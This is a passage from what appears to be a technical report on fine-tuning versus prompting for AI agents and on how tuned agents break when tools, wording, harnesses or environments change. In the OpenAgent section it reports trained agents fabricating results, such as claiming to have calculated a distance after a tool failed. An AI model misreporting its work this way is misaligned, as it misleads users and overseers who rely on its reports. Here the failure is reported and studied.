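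On mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%. The model in that experiment was also poor at following instructions, which limits how much any prompt can help.

Combining GEPA with reinforcement learning helps most when the model fails at everything at first, because reinforcement learning alone then has no successes to build on. On an artificial puzzle about finding paths through a network, reward stayed near zero for about 250 training steps with reinforcement learning alone. When GEPA was added, it used explanations of failed paths to write a prompt that let the model solve a few puzzles, and rewards began to rise at around step 50.

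### Private knowledge: the C3 AI case

C3 AI sells software for building business applications, and its programmers use an in-house language, the C3 AI Type System, that doesn't appear in public training data. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company first tried prompting alone. The test has 97 programming tasks, each an empty function with a description of what it should do, and a program runs the finished code.

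Giving frontier models documents retrieved in a single search did not measurably improve their pass rate, which was 11%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 60% to 61% of the tasks when they ran as agents that could look things up and use the platform's tools, but they took about two minutes per response. Narwhal, a 27-billion-parameter open model that the company had trained on its own code, passed 74% and took less than a second per response.

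Training began with continued pretraining on the company's private code. Reinforcement learning followed, with another model grading the answers against a checklist. Reinforcement learning on questions about the platform raised the score on unseen questions from 65% to 83%. It also added 6 to 8 points on the programming tasks, which that round of training hadn't included.

Narwhal beat the agents by about 13 tasks out of 97 on the company's own test. The company doesn't give the open model's score before training, so the gain from training is unknown, and it doesn't say whether its training code included solutions to any of the test tasks. It also reports no attempt to optimise the agents' instructions automatically, or to build up a playbook like ACE's. A better-prompted agent might have matched Narwhal's accuracy, but it would have had much more trouble matching its speed, which matters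 a lot for suggesting code while somebody types.

### The case for prompting first

Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To* that most teams should try harder with prompts before they train anything. He guesses that 75% of the teams he sees fine-tuning could get good results with simpler methods. His reasons are mostly practical, since training means collecting data, running the job and working out how to serve the new model. The evidence on weak baselines supports him. A team that compares its tuned model only with a one-line prompt can't know whether simpler methods would have worked.

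Ng knows of no better way than fine-tuning for the other 25%. His examples include an agent that calls the right tool 95% of the time when the business needs 99%, and a decision that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether to refund a frustrated customer or pass them to a manager. If people need to see many cases before they get such a decision right, a written policy won't be enough for a model either.

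That second example is less decisive than it looks, because a company can retrieve similar past cases instead of writing the rule down. Ferraz and colleagues' results suggest trying this before SFT, then training the model to use the retrieved cases if retrieval alone isn't enough.

Ng also recommends retrieval over fine-tuning for knowledge that the model lacks, but C3 AI's experience is evidence against this. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) found that these companies had generally tried easier options first. He thinks retrieval suits information that changes often or is too big to store in the weights, while continued pretraining suits a field whose language and methods are scarce in public data. A model can read a few pages of warranty policy and apply them at once, but access to the manual for a private programming language doesn't make it fluent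 in that language.

Light fine-tuning also fell short for Thomson Reuters, which makes legal research software. The company began with commercial models and simple LoRA training, but according to Lorica, the tuned models got better at the tasks it had chosen and worse at others. It then moved to continued pretraining on a mixture of 200 billion tokens. The resulting model now handles 5% to 10% of the AI work in the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large batches of contracts. Prompted commercial models and smaller models do the rest.

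## What breaks when the tools, wording or feedback change?

A fine-tuned agent can also get worse at the job it was trained for. Suppose the kettle shop changes its payment provider, and the tool `process_refund` becomes `issue_credit`, while the customers, the returns policy and the right outcome stay the same. A prompted model usually picks the new tool from the list in its input, but a tuned model may keep requesting the old one. In tests of such changes, fine-tuned open models generally lost much more performance than prompted ones, and a few lost everything they had gained from fine-tuning. Including similar changes in the training data recovers much of the loss, at least when the real changes resemble the ones in the data.

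### A sandbox with one thing changed at a time

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a systematic test called OpenAgent. Their agent uses 12 simulated tools to answer questions about places in Beijing, such as the distance between two addresses or the price of a child's ticket. Each task takes one to six steps. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They trained the open Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples, once with SFT and once with RFT (using GRPO), and tested both versions on 880 questions about places absent from the training data.

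They then changed the wording of requests and tools, what the tools return, the rules for combining tools, and whether the task is possible. They call these four groups of changes tiers. The table shows accuracy after some of the changes. Where a change affects a single tool, the figures are for the tool that gives adult ticket prices.

| Change | Untrained | After SFT | After RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
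| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request buried in polite chatter | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tool results in a new format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Tool name replaced by a random code | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Old tool name, new purpose | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Error message that names a replacement tool | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Tool returns nothing | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Order of look-ups reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

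The trained models still beat the untrained one in every row, but the gain from SFT shrank from 53 points to about 20 when the tool's purpose changed or the order was reversed. RFT held up better than SFT on most changes to the tools but worse on long-winded requests, where padding around the question lowered the RFT model's score by 30 points and the SFT model's by 7.

### Four failures

**Relying on a tool's name.** Lv and colleagues kept the name `get_adult_cost_by_name` but changed the description to say that the tool now calculates only service fees and must not be used for ticket prices. A new tool with an unfamiliar name gave the price. After SFT, 23% of the model's calls went to the old tool, compared with 5% after RFT and 2% before any training. In another test, they changed the distance tool's description to say that it returns a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for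 testing the connection. One trained agent repeated this description in its reasoning, called the tool anyway and gave the result, 300, as the distance between the two places in the question. Adding a "1" to the middle of the ticket tool's name cut the SFT model's accuracy from 82.3% to 66.9%.

The SFT agent ignored an instruction in the feedback when the distance tool returned an error message that its mode setting had changed and now had to be 3. It made up a meaning for the new mode and looked up an unrelated phone number, while the RFT agent sent the same request again with the mode set to 3. Changes of this kind didn't lower the untrained model's score, but the SFT model's fell to between 56% and 59%. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the SFT trajectories all being clean, so that every tool result confirmed the previous step and the model had no reason to learn to respond to it. An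 RFT model runs into errors during its own attempts and loses reward if it ignores them. But RFT helped much less when the tool returned nothing, since an empty result gives no indication of what to do next.

**Keeping the old order of steps.** In the training tasks, an agent that had a place's name and wanted its phone number had to look up the coordinates first. Lv and colleagues reversed this for the test, so that the name led to the phone number and the phone number to the coordinates. The tool descriptions stated the new order, but both trained models often kept following the old one, and both lost more than half of their accuracy. The SFT model scored between 13% and 17% after 200, 400 and 600 training steps, below the untrained model. It finished at 39.7%, with most of the recovery in the last 200 steps. Stopping training a little earlier would have produced a much worse agent on this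 test, with almost the same score on the ordinary test.

**Inventing an answer.** When the distance tool failed permanently and no other tool could replace it, the SFT agent claimed to have calculated the distance and gave a figure of 10,343.2 metres. The RFT agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then sometimes guessed 10,000 metres and sometimes correctly refused. Of the tasks with a fatal error, the untrained model refused 12.2% and the SFT model refused 0.2%. Both kinds of training used only tasks with an answer, and the RFT reward gave no credit for saying that there wasn't one. AgentScaler's models had a similar problem with faulty requests. In a shop, this failure could do more harm than the others, because the agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the payment system was down.

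### Training on disturbed examples

Lv and colleagues address this with perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, which replaces 30% of the clean SFT trajectories with altered ones. Some contain an unexpected tool response, such as a notice that the tool is obsolete, followed by the right correction. Others contain a fatal error and end in a refusal. In the rest, another model has reworded the tools' names and documentation.

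The next table gives the results after 800 training steps, on the test that Lv and colleagues considered hardest in each tier. The first three columns show the accuracy lost as a percentage of the score before the change, so a fall from 82.3% to 40.8% is a loss of 50.4%.

| Training data | Misleading tool name | Redirection to another tool | Tier 3 test | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
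| None (untrained model) | 29.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Clean trajectories only | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three disturbances | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6 |
| Unexpected feedback only | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2 |
| Reworded tools only | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Training on one kind of disturbance mostly helped the model handle that kind. Learning to recover from errors did almost nothing to teach it to refuse, and learning to refuse did little for recovery. Training with 20% disturbed data gave worse results than 30% on every test, and 40% was no better than 30%.

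Lv and colleagues label the Tier 3 test in the table as the reversed order of steps, but the table's figures for the untrained and SFT models match their detailed results for moving the agent to medical bookings, a different environment. On the reversed order itself, the SFT model lost 52%, and it isn't clear how much the disturbed data would help. The detailed results for redirection also differ from the table, with losses of 41% for the SFT model and 21% for the untrained one.

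The disturbances in the training data also closely resemble those in the test. Lv and colleagues generated them without using the test's specific variations, but both sets included redirected tools and fatal errors. The near-perfect refusal rate shows that a model can learn to refuse from examples of refusing. It is weaker evidence of how the model would handle kinds of problems missing from the training data.

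The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model in a small artificial world, but the same patterns appeared when the researchers replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both models. They tested no closed model, so the results don't show whether a company could avoid these failures by prompting one.

### Do closed models cope better?

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison for one kind of change, renaming the agent's actions. They tested three closed OpenAI models and a range of open ones in 16 simulated environments, first with the original action names, then with synonyms, then with meaningless symbols. The prompt still described what each action does.

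Their most striking result comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent can search and click. AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model that other researchers trained on trajectories from the same benchmark, scored 61.2 with the original action names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5 scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5. When "click" became "press", trained agents kept trying to click, even after feedback from the environment listed only "find" and "press" as valid.

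Gu and colleagues also trained newer open models on trajectories from a second benchmark. The table compares GPT-5-mini with Qwen3-14B before and after that training.

| Environment and action names | Qwen3-14B, untrained | Qwen3-14B, after SFT | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, original | 50.5 | 55.0 | 45.5 |
| ALFWorld, synonyms | 49.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| ALFWorld, symbols | 45.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 |
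| ScienceWorld, original | 54.6 | 81.2 | 62.4 |
| ScienceWorld, synonyms | 51.2 | 65.5 | 75.3 |
| ScienceWorld, symbols | 50.3 | 54.5 | 68.0 |
| WebShop, original | 9.6 | 88.9 | 21.9 |
| WebShop, synonyms | 9.4 | 84.0 | 6.7 |
| WebShop, symbols | 9.7 | 81.8 | 7.3 |

With the original names, the tuned model beats GPT-5-mini in all three environments. In ScienceWorld, fine-tuning adds 27 points and puts the tuned model 8 points ahead. When symbols replace the names there, fine-tuning adds only 4 points and the tuned model falls 18 points behind. In ALFWorld, renaming the actions leaves the tuned model worse than it was before training. A comparison that uses only the original names can therefore lead a company whose tools change often to choose the wrong model.

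The pattern reverses on WebShop, where the tuned model keeps nearly all of its lead and GPT-5-mini loses two thirds of its score. GPT-5-mini also fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on the first benchmark's version of WebShop when symbols replaced the names, so closed models can fail under these changes too. Some of the movement is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for synonyms to have raised GPT-5-mini's ScienceWorld score by 13 points.

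Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly an agent prefers the names from its training. They gave it both the old and the new name for every action, either of which would work, and calculated

IR = exp( (1/K) · Σₖ log[(oₖ + 1) / (sₖ + 1)] )

where K is the number of tasks, and oₖ and sₖ count how often the agent used the old names and the synonyms in task k. An agent with no preference scores about 1. One that used the old names nine times in every task and never used the synonyms would score 10. In ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 and two AgentLM models scored 9.9 and 15.5. In WebShop, though, the AgentLM models scored about 1, despite their collapse when the old names disappeared. An agent that will use either name when it has both can still fail when it has only the new one, so the measure can't replace a test with the old names removed.

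Teams can run such a test during training. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on database tasks, its score with the original names rose early on while its score with new names fell, then recovered with more training. Choosing which version to save by the score with the original names alone could have meant saving one that did poorly with new names.

Small open models can depend on tool names even without task-specific training. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that light misspellings in tool names cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at choosing a tool from 58.1% to 37.1%, even though the descriptions were intact. The paper proposes renaming the tools to suit the model, using names generated from the descriptions. In most tests, these names gave better results than the correctly spelled originals. Renaming also costs little, because the company changes only its tool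 list and doesn't train the model.

Wording elsewhere in the prompt can matter just as much. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the share of attempts in which the untuned Qwen2.5 72B called its tool varied by 99 percentage points across wordings of one set of tasks. The variation disappeared when every version ended with the same sentence about the output format. Phi-4, a smaller open model, still varied by 31 points. Prompted open models aren't a safe choice by default, and a team may blame training for a failure that its own prompt caused.

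Some changes are hard for nearly every model. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 single-request tasks and tested 21 models, including OpenAI's closed o4-mini. Most of the disturbances came from bug reports about real agent software. Typos and rephrasing lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading information about tools, such as a wrong tool with "Fast" or "Budget" in its name, lowered it by about 40%. A failed first call, such as a timeout, lowered it by about 30%. Larger models weren't reliably better at handling misleading tool information or failed calls.

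*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models and found that changes to what a tool returns did more damage than changes to its name and description. This matters for a company with a tuned model because it can often keep a tool's old name in its own software but has less control over what a supplier's system returns.

### Hiding the names

If a model relies too much on tool names, one remedy is to hide them during training. The 2024 Hammer models used an early version of this called function masking. Their developers replaced the names of tools and their inputs with random strings in the training data, so the models had to choose tools by their descriptions.

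This removes only one of the shortcuts a model can learn. A model can also learn to pick a tool by its position in the list, as Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with neutral names and added one near-duplicate tool to each training example, without shuffling the list. On a test where the right choice was the cheaper or faster of two equivalent tools, the model scored 70.8% when the right tool came first and 16.5% when the other tool came first.

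They also trained the same model with ordinary RFT, using GRPO. On the Berkeley function-calling test, this raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3% on unchanged tasks, but only from 33.9% to 40.6% on average on tasks with added typos, distractor tools or better-value alternatives. The gap between unchanged and changed tasks grew from 30 points to 33. With a newer 4-billion-parameter model, already trained by its makers to use tools, the gap was 10 points before the extra training and 8 after. Some of the fragility in older studies may therefore come from their older base models.

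Tajdini and colleagues' own method presents each training example in two versions, with different names, a different order and some extra inferior tools in one of them. Training then penalises the model if its probabilities of choosing equivalent tools differ between the two. When the agent runs, software replaces all tool names with neutral codes and translates the model's requests back. The method raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average on changed tasks from 40.6% to 56.1%, but training on varied tool lists without the penalty reached 54.2%.

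They also used the method to repair AgentLM-7B, a smaller version of the model whose score collapsed in WebShop. Renaming "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" had cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5, and after the repair it scored 76.0 with the new names. When the names were swapped, so that "search" meant click and "click" meant search, both the original and repaired models scored zero unless the software hid the names. In longer customer-service conversations, ordinary GRPO training gave higher scores than the new method, with or without changes to the tools.

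Zhou and colleagues took the simpler route of replacing the clean data in a published RFT recipe with examples that had typos, duplicate tools or misleading descriptions. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model recovered about 27% of the accuracy that the original recipe's model lost to misleading information. It also recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to failed calls, although its training examples contained none. So some robustness carries over to problems left out of training, but most of the loss remained.

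### Moving to another harness

A new harness changes the tool names, instructions and feedback at once. Thangarajah and colleagues found that SWE-Lego scored below its own base model in OpenCode, but that was an extreme case, caused by a mismatch in format. Their results for Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, a coding model trained on OpenHands trajectories, are more typical. It scored 49.7% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, 46.0% in Claude Code and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. Training raised its score over the base model by 24.5 points in OpenHands but 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, so anyone who relied on the OpenHands result would expect almost four times the benefit that a mini-swe-agent user gets.

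Training on varied data only partly solved the problem. Nex-N1, a version of Qwen3-32B tuned on trajectories in many formats, did as well in Claude Code (50.8%) as in OpenHands (50.5%), but scored 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues blame fine-tuning for this kind of drop and describe the models as comparable across harnesses before it. Their own data only partly support this, since Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-swe-agent without fine-tuning. Mini-swe-agent gives a model very little help, so part of Nex-N1's drop there is not due to fine-tuning.

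They attribute the rest to a tuned model learning its harness's way of planning: how to split up the work, when to stop reading and start editing, and what to do after a failure. They trained a model on 576 successful trajectories collected in Claude Code, each beginning with an explicit plan. Its scores also rose in harnesses it hadn't trained in.

Agents trained with RFT seem to transfer to a new harness more easily than those trained with SFT. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained 30-billion-parameter models to carry out machine-learning projects, then ran them in MLE-Agent, a harness that neither the SFT nor the RFT model had trained in. There, 83.9% of the RFT model's submissions were valid, compared with 17.7% of the SFT model's. This agrees with the OpenAgent results, and the reason may be the same.

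A team that controls its harness can also fit the harness to the model. *CoTrace* (2026) does this for terminal agents. After SFT, the same model solved 24.7% of a set of software repairs in mini-swe-agent and 35.0% in the harness developed alongside it. Attempts that ended without a proposed fix fell from 155 to 64. But the gains from training largely disappeared when the model ran in someone else's harness.

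Training in several harnesses reduces a model's dependence on any one of them but doesn't remove it. *Harness-S* (2026) trains one model with a set of related harnesses, each of which rescues it from different failures, so that it learns to succeed without their help. The model kept its advantage in Claude Code and OpenClaw, which weren't used in training, and beat a model trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses. It still scored lower in those two harnesses than in the one it had trained for.

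Large developers can train on a much wider range of tools and formats. DeepSeek ran its open model V4.1-Flash in several harnesses without changing the weights. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it reports that performance held up and credits the variety of tools and formats in its training data. A company that downloads such a model gets that flexibility without further training, but may lose some of it by tuning the model on trajectories from a single harness.

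*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) explains that an improved harness can at first lower a tuned model's score, because the model's habits fit the old one. Switching can still be worthwhile if the model is trained further. In experiments on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, an agent trained further with a new feature that let it send several clicks at once did better than one that continued training in the original harness.

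## Does training in one environment help or hurt in others?

If the kettle shop trains an agent to answer questions by searching its documents, then uses it to order stock from a supplier's website, the tools, goal and feedback all change at once. This is a bigger shift than a renamed refund tool. In a systematic test of such moves, training greatly improved agents in the environments where they had trained, but raised their scores elsewhere by about 3 points on average. One agent lost nearly two thirds of its score in a new environment. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to change, including general knowledge and the refusal of harmful requests.

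### Five agents in five environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained the open Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by RFT, using GRPO with eight attempts at each task. They used five text environments:

- **WebShop**, the simulated online shop, where the agent searches and clicks
- **SearchQA**, factual questions with a search engine
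- **TextCraft**, a game about making items from recipes
- **ALFWorld**, the simulation of household chores
- **BabyAI**, a grid of rooms where the agent moves around and handles objects

They trained a separate agent in each of five environments, then tested every agent in all five. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, with the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
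|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

In the training environment, gains ranged from 15 to 65 points for the larger model and from 18 to 79 for the smaller one. In the other environments, gains averaged 3.4 points for the larger model and 3.3 for the smaller. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in those other environments went up.

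The 3.4-point average overstates the typical gain because most of it comes from BabyAI. Agents trained in other environments gained 10.6 points in BabyAI, but under 2 points on average in the other four. BabyAI is the easiest of the five for the base model. It needs no background knowledge and lists the available actions at every step. In SearchQA and ALFWorld, training in other environments added nothing on average. Both require actions in a strict format and reward only complete success. ALFWorld also answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives the agent no hint about what to fix.

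Transfer within one environment was much stronger. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A refund agent trained on simple cases may therefore handle complicated refunds well without getting any better at ordering stock.

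The study didn't test SFT or a closed model, so it can't show whether a prompted closed model would have done better than these agents outside their training environments.

### The best transfer and the worst

Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, the best transfer in the study. Both environments involve searching. The untrained agent pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar, got irrelevant products, and struggled to find the useful details in long pages of HTML. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item.

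The benefit went mostly one way, as training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points. WebShop rewards a partly correct purchase, while SearchQA requires an exact answer, and finding it often takes several searches, each more specific than the last. On one SearchQA question, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search and giving the same wrong answer.

The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's list of available actions, which the agent came to depend on during training. WebShop has no such list, and the agent failed to produce valid actions there.

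That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same BabyAI tasks with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Its low starting score left less room for a drop, but that doesn't explain the 13-point gain. A team can't safely predict this kind of transfer from a description of the two environments, and would have to test the agent it trained.

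### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. On average, the second round lowered the score in the first environment by only 2 points. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop, down from 86.5 before the second round. The largest loss was 9 points, in TextCraft after further training on SearchQA.

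Training in the first environment usually didn't improve the agent's score in the second, though. In Xi and colleagues' detailed results, the agent scored lower in the second environment than an agent trained only there in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average shortfall across all pairs was 2.3 points, and the largest was in BabyAI after ALFWorld, where the agent scored 75.6 against 88.8 for the one trained only in BabyAI. The paper nevertheless says that sequential training matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone.

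Training in BabyAI also hurt the WebShop scores of most agents that had first trained in another environment. The TextCraft agent's score, for example, fell from 38.3 to 23.0. The two agents that trained in WebShop, either before or after BabyAI, avoided the problem and scored above 83 there.

The order of the training environments affected how well an agent did in environments it hadn't trained in. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an easy environment to a hard one works better. They found some support for an easy-to-hard order within single environments too, but it gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

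Finally, they compared training on all five environments in sequence, in two different orders, with training on a random mixture of them. The results were similar, with some forgetting of ALFWorld and SearchQA during the long sequences. A company that knows its agent's jobs in advance can train on them together, and one that adds a job later can usually train further without losing much performance on the earlier ones.

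### How the transferred agents fail

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight types. In every setting, more than 10% of the failures came from agents settling on an answer without checking it. They think training makes agents overconfident, but they compared trained agents only with one another, so the untrained model may have had the same fault.

The agent trained on SearchQA guessed when it should have searched in 23.8% of its failures there, compared with 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere, so the training did not eliminate this mistake. On WebShop, contradicting or forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures by the agent trained there, but 21.9% for the others. WebShop returns long pages, and an agent that hasn't learned which parts matter seems to lose track of what it has already done.

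### Training on many tasks at once

An older approach, which several teams tried in 2023 and 2024, was to apply SFT to trajectories from many kinds of task in the hope that the model would learn general agent skills.

AgentTuning (2023), an early attempt, trained Llama 2 on 1,866 trajectories from six tasks, mixed with ordinary conversations. This produced the AgentLM models whose WebShop scores collapsed when "click" became "press". Their gains on new tasks were modest. In *AGENTBANK* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), AgentLM-13B averaged 23.3 on new tasks, compared with 15.7 for its base model and 25.6 for Vicuna-13B, which was tuned on general conversations with no agent data. Song and colleagues point out that 80% of AgentLM's training data was general conversation, so much of its improvement on new tasks probably came from following instructions better.

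Agent trajectories usually follow a rigid template of thoughts, actions and structured inputs. In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned this template very quickly, while its errors on the content of the steps stayed high. They rewrote the trajectories as ordinary conversations so that more of the training went into reasoning. They also added examples in which the right response was not to use a tool, such as when a user only wants to chat although tools are available.

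One fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B averaged 41.7 on five tests outside its training data, compared with 27.2 for the base model and 47.8 for GPT-3.5. Training with AgentTuning's recipe on the same amount of data gave an average of 38.2. Adding training examples without tool use made little difference on ordinary tool tasks but raised the score on a test of avoiding unwanted tool use from 84.5 to 89.1.

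In the same comparison, the 7-billion-parameter FireAct model averaged 16.6, well below its base model. It did better than the base model on HotpotQA, the kind of task it was trained on, but its score on a general test of tool use fell from 27.4 to 9.3.

Song and colleagues' AgentBank is the largest of these collections, with 51,287 trajectories from 16 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web use and simulated physical environments. Earlier collections kept only the tasks that GPT-4 could solve, which left out the hard ones. On some tasks, when GPT-4 failed, Song and colleagues gave it its failed attempt and the correct answer, had it write a new trajectory, and ran the new actions to check them.

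They trained Llama 2 on this data, along with some general conversations and code. The table compares the fine-tuned Llama 2 with prompted GPT-3.5 on nine tasks from the collection and five new ones.

| Model and tasks | Base | After training | Lift | GPT-3.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tasks in the collection | 6.2 | 41.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 | 34.0 |
| 7B, new tasks | 5.5 | 29.5 | 24.0 | 41.3 | 35.8 |
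| 13B, tasks in the collection | 9.4 | 50.1 | 40.7 | 40.2 | 30.8 |
| 13B, new tasks | 15.7 | 35.5 | 19.8 | 41.3 | 25.6 |

Both models beat GPT-3.5 on the familiar tasks and lost to it on the new ones. GPT-4 was ahead everywhere, with 59.8 and 53.6.

The gain of 20 or more points on new tasks, compared with 3 for Xi and colleagues, is partly due to how closely those tasks resembled the training data. Each belonged to one of the five skills covered in training, and the agent used the same format of written reasoning followed by an action. Llama 2 also started near zero, so just learning to take part in the loop raised its score a lot.

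Song and colleagues' results support this reading. They found that weaker base models gained more, and that Mistral and Llama 3 improved only modestly compared with Llama 2. On MiniWoB++, the set of small web tasks, training raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.4 to 24.2. CodeLlama-7B, already trained heavily on code, scored 41.3 before the agent training and 42.2 after.

Xi and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. Their 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 51 points in the environments it had trained in, compared with 41 for the larger model, but the two gained about the same in other environments. A company that fine-tunes one of today's much stronger open models on a varied collection of public trajectories should expect far smaller gains than Llama 2's.

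In AgentBank, training on more varied tasks improved results on new tasks, while the benefit of more trajectories levelled off. The written reasoning mattered mainly for transfer. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's score barely changed on familiar tasks, from 41.6 to 41.2, but fell from 29.5 to 22.8 on new ones, a loss that a team testing only on its own tasks would have missed.

### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

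Xi and colleagues used only RFT. According to a popular claim, SFT would have transferred worse. That claim comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained the open Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed the rules.

In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each prompt stated the current rules. Each task had a text version and an image version. The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rules.

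| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT left the model worse than it started on every test. But both arms began with a model that had already been through some SFT, so the experiment doesn't compare pure RFT with pure SFT. Without that initial SFT, RFT failed in the card game because the untrained model wrote long, rambling replies that the scoring program couldn't use. RFT also failed when the model had been through too much SFT. And the RFT gains depended on a checker that let the model try again after a wrong answer. In the text card game, ten rounds of checking raised the score under the new rules by 6 points, compared with half a point for a single round.

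Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. To find the cause, they told the model to answer with numbers, such as 1 for "up", in a version of Sokoban that still accepted only the old words. The SFT model did about as well as in the original game, so it had kept its skill at the puzzle and was ignoring the instruction. It had learned to do so because the instruction never changed during training.

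Lin and colleagues varied the instructions by replacing the four action names in each Sokoban example with random words and defining those words in the prompt. This largely fixed the problem with new names and kept performance on the original task high. The result agrees with the tests in which disturbed training examples made agents more robust to changed tools. To help with harder puzzles, they also trained the model on written reasoning, and the combination matched or beat RFT on their tests.

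Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that SFT usually generalizes worse than RFT because it gets less data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RFT raised the model's average score on those twelve tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem matched RFT at mathematics but did worse on the other tests.

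RFT, however, had learned from eight attempts per problem. SFT nearly matched RFT when Hou and colleagues trained it on as many correct solutions as RFT had produced, about 39,000. It matched RFT when they also added 98,000 wrong solutions, to equal RFT's total. The wrong solutions probably helped because they contain many correct steps, as failed agent trajectories do. SFT outperformed RFT when trained on a mix of 90% solutions from the RFT-trained model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

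Three of the twelve tests account for about 8 of RFT's 10 points. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2%, about what random guessing among ten options would give. The base model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so some of the "generalisation" may be learning to state an answer in a format that can be scored.

Both rebuttals have a practical weakness because they relied on data from RFT-trained models. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model they had already trained by RFT on each task, and most of Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from the RFT-trained model. In Hou and colleagues' smaller comparison, data from Qwen3-14B alone transferred worse. SFT can transfer as well as RFT, but a team may have to do RFT first to get the data, and it would then already have the RFT model.

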